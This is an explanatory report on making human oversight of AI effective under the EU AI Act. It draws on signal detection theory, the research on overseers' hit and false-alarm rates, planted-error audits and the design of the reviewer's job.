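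These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new date for systems with a listed high-risk use is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. That date covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain Articles 14, 26 and 27. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, as the trade body Leaseurope reports in *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

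The EU said it delayed the rules so that the standards and support measures needed to clarify them would be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Those standards could specify how a provider should show that overseers catch errors. In the meantime, Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it leaves a loophole for decisions in which a person takes a token part.

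## What makes a human check effective

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, but it does not define "effectively". Researchers have tried to define it by listing what an overseer needs, and by working out the minimum number of errors she must catch and the maximum she may cause for her check to be worthwhile. Many systems already depend on human checks. In a study by Pan and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, 74 per cent of 86 agent systems in use relied mainly on human evaluation.

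### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power. She can change the system's output or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her objections.
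- Epistemic access. She knows enough about the system, the risk and her options to see when to act and what to do.
- Self-control. She can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk, and gives proper weight to other people's interests as she does so.

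A hiring manager may meet every condition except the last. Suppose her company asks her to invite the best candidates and also to correct unfairness in the program that ranks them. If she can correct the unfairness only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict.

The first three conditions match a common account of moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an official is not responsible for a decision they could not change or could not have known was wrong. Overseers seem to feel this too. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

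A measure can help with one condition and harm another. An overseer may be more attentive if she has to justify her decisions. But if she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she may let a wrong output stand to avoid the paperwork. A company could also ask her to justify some of the outputs she accepts.

The conditions are hard to apply because they require "sufficient" power and knowledge. Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient, since that depends on the setting. A company can check whether a planner has permission to change a forecast, but it has to test her to find out whether she knows enough to recognise a bad one.

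Even complete information may not be enough to make a human check effective. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw a student's five answers, already labelled correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, for which the fair mark was 8, and others saw only one, for which it was 2. The researchers attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an algorithm.

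When the suggested mark was 3 points too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.59 if it came from an algorithm. In the researchers' statistical model, the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 per cent of the gap when the suggestion came from a colleague. When the suggested mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. Teachers could enter any mark and had the facts to work out the fair one, but their marks were on average about half as far from it as the suggestion was. However, they were answering a survey about an invented case, and might take more care with a real student.

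### From one overseer to several layers

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. They group the factors that affect it into human factors such as skill and motivation, technical factors such as warnings and interfaces, and organisational factors such as time and clear responsibilities. Sterz and colleagues group them in much the same way, but *Keeping an Eye on AI*, the newer framework, gives more detail about how a check proceeds and who should carry it out.

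For a human check to work, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must also be able to intervene, and a workable intervention must exist. Suppose a planner is checking a forecast of chair sales that is too high because of last year's hotel order. If the program doesn't show the order, she needs better data. If the order is on the tenth screen, she needs a better display. If she sees it but wrongly assumes that the hotel buys chairs every year, she needs to talk to the sales department.

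Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into at least three layers. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient in real time. A clinical safety officer or developer looks for patterns across many patients, and may have the system retrained. A compliance officer enforces laws and contracts. Someone who looks across many cases can catch discrimination that a recruiter reviewing single applications would miss because it shows only in the totals.

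Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, the template revealed a gap in the plan, the risk that two overseers would each leave the work to the other. The researchers did not measure whether using the template reduces harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating error detection as a problem in signal detection theory. The theory separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily she reports one of them. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output:

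| | Overseer intervenes | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is correct | False alarm | Correct rejection (she rightly rejects the idea that there is an error) |

These are the same four outcomes as in the experiments on advice, with different names. A miss is overreliance, and a false alarm is underreliance. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs on which she intervenes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct outputs on which she intervenes.

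In the simplest version of the theory, every output gives the overseer some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions form two bell curves of the same width, one for correct outputs and one, further along the scale, for wrong outputs. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the curves:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. An overseer who intervenes equally often whether outputs are right or wrong has a d′ of 0.

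A reviewer's threshold is how suspicious an output must look before she intervenes. If she lowers it, she catches more errors but also flags more correct work. Telling staff to "be more critical" may change only their threshold, while better information can increase their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. In two online experiments reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people's error detection changed significantly with the information they received beforehand and with how the researchers presented information during the task. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which concerns AI models that audit recommendations, proposes that a longer record of the work can lower the auditor's threshold, so that it rejects more correct work without necessarily becoming less sensitive.

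Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, but an organisation first has to choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether a recruiter's override of a rejection counts as a hit or a false alarm.

### Why a careful reviewer can add errors

Suppose the forecasting program makes 1,000 recommendations to reorder a product or hold off, and 20 are wrong. The planner overrides 70 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the correct ones. Because there are only two options, each override either fixes an error or creates one.

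- Of the 20 wrong recommendations, she fixes 14 and misses 6.
- Of the 980 correct ones, she overrides 98.
- The company ends up with 6 + 98 = 104 errors instead of 20.

If e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the earlier condition for improving on the program becomes

H × e > F × (1 − e)

With a hit rate of 70 per cent, she corrects 14 of the 20 errors. The company is better off only if she wrongly overrides at most 13 of the 980 correct recommendations, so F has to be below 0.014/0.98, or about 1.4 per cent. Even if she caught all 20 errors, F would have to stay below about 2 per cent.

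The limit gets stricter as errors become rarer, because she has fewer errors to fix and more correct recommendations to spoil. The table keeps her hit rate at 70 per cent and her false-alarm rate at 10 per cent:

| Wrong before review (of 1,000) | Wrong after review | Share of her overrides that are right | False-alarm rate she must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 64% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 110 | 27% | 3.7% |
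| 20 | 104 | 12.5% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 101 | 3% | 0.35% |

Overriding less often would make her do less harm, but it would barely reduce the total number of errors. Her rates imply a d′ of about 1.8. If this stays the same and she raises her threshold until her false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, her hit rate falls to about 30 per cent, so she fixes 6 errors and creates about 10. At the best possible threshold, she would fix about 2 errors and create 1, reducing the total from 20 to 19. To be useful, she has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, for example by using information that the program lacks. If she could keep her hit rate at 70 per cent with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, about 16 errors would remain.

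The calculation treats both kinds of error as equally costly. In a pharmacy, as *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* explains, a false alarm may cause a minor disruption, while a miss may give a patient the wrong pills. Signal detection theory takes account of this in the best threshold, which, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out, depends on costs and benefits and on how common the signal is. In terms of costs alone:

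β* = [(1 − e)/e] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The overseer should intervene when the evidence she sees is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. If 2 per cent of outputs are wrong and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, β* is 49. The planner in the example intervenes when the evidence is only about twice as likely to come from a wrong output, which is far too soon. If a miss does seven times as much harm as a false alarm, β* falls to 7. Her original review would then break even, because fixing 14 errors would prevent as much harm as the 98 errors she creates would cause.

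A company can also reduce the harm from false alarms by having someone else examine the 112 recommendations she flags before anyone changes them. If this second check were perfect, only the 6 errors she missed would remain.

The table probably overstates how well review works when errors are rare, because it assumes that she still catches 70 per cent of them. Sterz and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Manzey on "learned carelessness", in which people pay less attention to a reliable system after working with it for some time without bad consequences.

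### Designing the overseer's job

A checker's attention depends partly on the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading in computer science or psychology. Participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They then discussed what would help them and designed interfaces on paper.

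Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they later judged inefficient. Some felt bored, useless or stressed. One participant, who looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, had a better experience than the rest. Others considered checking the answers that were easiest or most fun to mark, which might keep an overseer attentive but would leave errors in the other answers uncaught.

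The participants asked for a clear role, insight into the AI's abilities and reasoning, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with colleagues and with the AI. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because the buttons drew them back into marking. One participant wanted to start with the answers about which the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". One group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers with other tutors.

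Faas and colleagues connect these requests with SMART, a model of work design that says good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. For an overseer, this has several consequences:

- Variety. Rechecking obvious cases is monotonous, so the interface can mix different kinds of case and bring ambiguous ones forward.
- Feedback. She needs to see what her interventions achieved, such as how many students passed because she corrected an error.
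- Autonomy. She can choose when to check and which cases to examine, but too much freedom without a clear role leaves her unsure what the job is.
- Workload. Sorting, progress displays and reminders to take breaks can make the task manageable, though managers still have to assign a reasonable amount of work.

These aims can conflict. Showing an overseer how many answers she hasn't checked gives her feedback, but it may also push her to check everything. A chatty AI colleague might make her work less lonely, but it might also make her judgement less independent.

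The workshops are evidence of what 12 people aged 20 to 32 wanted after a short exercise. Faas and colleagues did not test the paper designs or report whether they would help people catch more errors. Sorting forecasts by the AI's confidence, for instance, would hide errors in the forecasts it is confident about. A planner who checks the least confident forecasts first should therefore also get a few chosen at random.

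### Planting errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether human oversight of AI meets legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer knows about automation bias". This takes few resources, but a company could satisfy every item even if its overseers catch no errors. Researchers can instead observe overseers at work and count the errors they detect and correct. Such tests need expertise, may not apply to other settings, and might need repeating whenever the system or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two by running a test where the checklist gives no clear answer, but they did not try this.

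Counting naturally occurring errors is slow when they are rare. If a planner catches 14 of 20, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 48 to 85 per cent. An organisation can get a better estimate by planting errors. If she catches 70 of 100 planted errors, the range narrows to about 60 to 78 per cent.

*EduPanel* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which experts reviewed ratings of teaching videos by a system of three AI agents. The experts disagreed with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. They caught 29 per cent of 2-point errors and 55 per cent of 4-point errors, so the result of such a test depends on the size of the planted errors.

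The effect of a check also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the ratings in the study concerned planted errors. If experts had corrected every error they caught and spoiled every correct output they disputed, their review would have reduced errors from about 245 to 213 per 1,000. If they had caught errors and disputed correct outputs at the same rates, but started with only 20 errors per 1,000, their review would have increased errors to 109. An organisation should therefore recalculate the effect of a check using the error rate it expects in normal work, although people may behave differently when errors are rare.

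### Comparing results with and without review

A check that catches some errors may still not improve the outcome. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) suggest two possible standards: people with the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it.

Researchers asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They told the participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests. Its accuracy then fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and zero.

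In the first block, physicians with AI advice were right 81 per cent of the time, worse than the AI alone. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right 58 per cent of the time, worse than physicians did before seeing its advice. From the second block onwards, physicians with advice did better than the AI alone but worse than unaided physicians. A hospital that made only one of these comparisons would have missed a problem. Requiring physicians to decide before seeing the advice, a form of cognitive forcing, did not improve their results overall.

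Only 6 of the 48 physicians reported afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Their confidence in their own diagnoses fell before their trust in the AI did. This was a laboratory task without a patient to examine, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. But a hospital that tracked the AI's accuracy across all its patients could detect such a decline without relying on any one physician to notice it.

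### Counting corrections and harmful overrides

Comparing error totals can hide what reviewers are doing. If a planner's review leaves the number of errors unchanged, she may have overridden nothing, or she may have fixed 50 errors and created 50. In the second case, the company should find out which overrides work and limit the rest.

Researchers need to count the errors people detect separately from the errors they correct. In *EduPanel*, experts often recognised a problem in the AI's output but left their own rating unchanged. They changed 21 per cent of their ratings when the output contained a planted error, and 17 per cent when it was correct.

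The UK Information Commissioner's Office recommends in *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, that organisations log overrides and the reasons for them, test the process on a sample of decisions, and give reviewers manageable caseloads. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The guidance does not report how well these measures work.

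A log of overrides omits the errors that reviewers accepted, so the sample has to include decisions they left unchanged. The ICO describes hiring processes in which meaningful human involvement varies between applicants. A manager weighs the successful candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects a low-scoring candidate with one click. An employer that examined only the people it hired would conclude that its managers review applications carefully. Counting clicks would not reliably measure care either, since Dissanayake and colleagues caution that a reviewer who does little on screen may be thinking hard, while a busy one may be checking superficially.

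There is much less evidence from real workplaces. The technical fault in Allegheny County accidentally created something close to a planted-error test, and call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. A test of oversight must compare the algorithm's decisions with and without a judge, and the studies of judges in Kentucky and Virginia did not do this. If adopted, Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before using it would make such comparisons routine.

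A company with less at stake can start sooner. With the planner's agreement, the garden furniture company could add a few wrong recommendations each week to the real ones she reviews, and remove any she missed before the purchasing department acted on them. If the company already records the program's recommendations and her changes, it can also count at the end of the season how many errors she fixed and how many she introduced.
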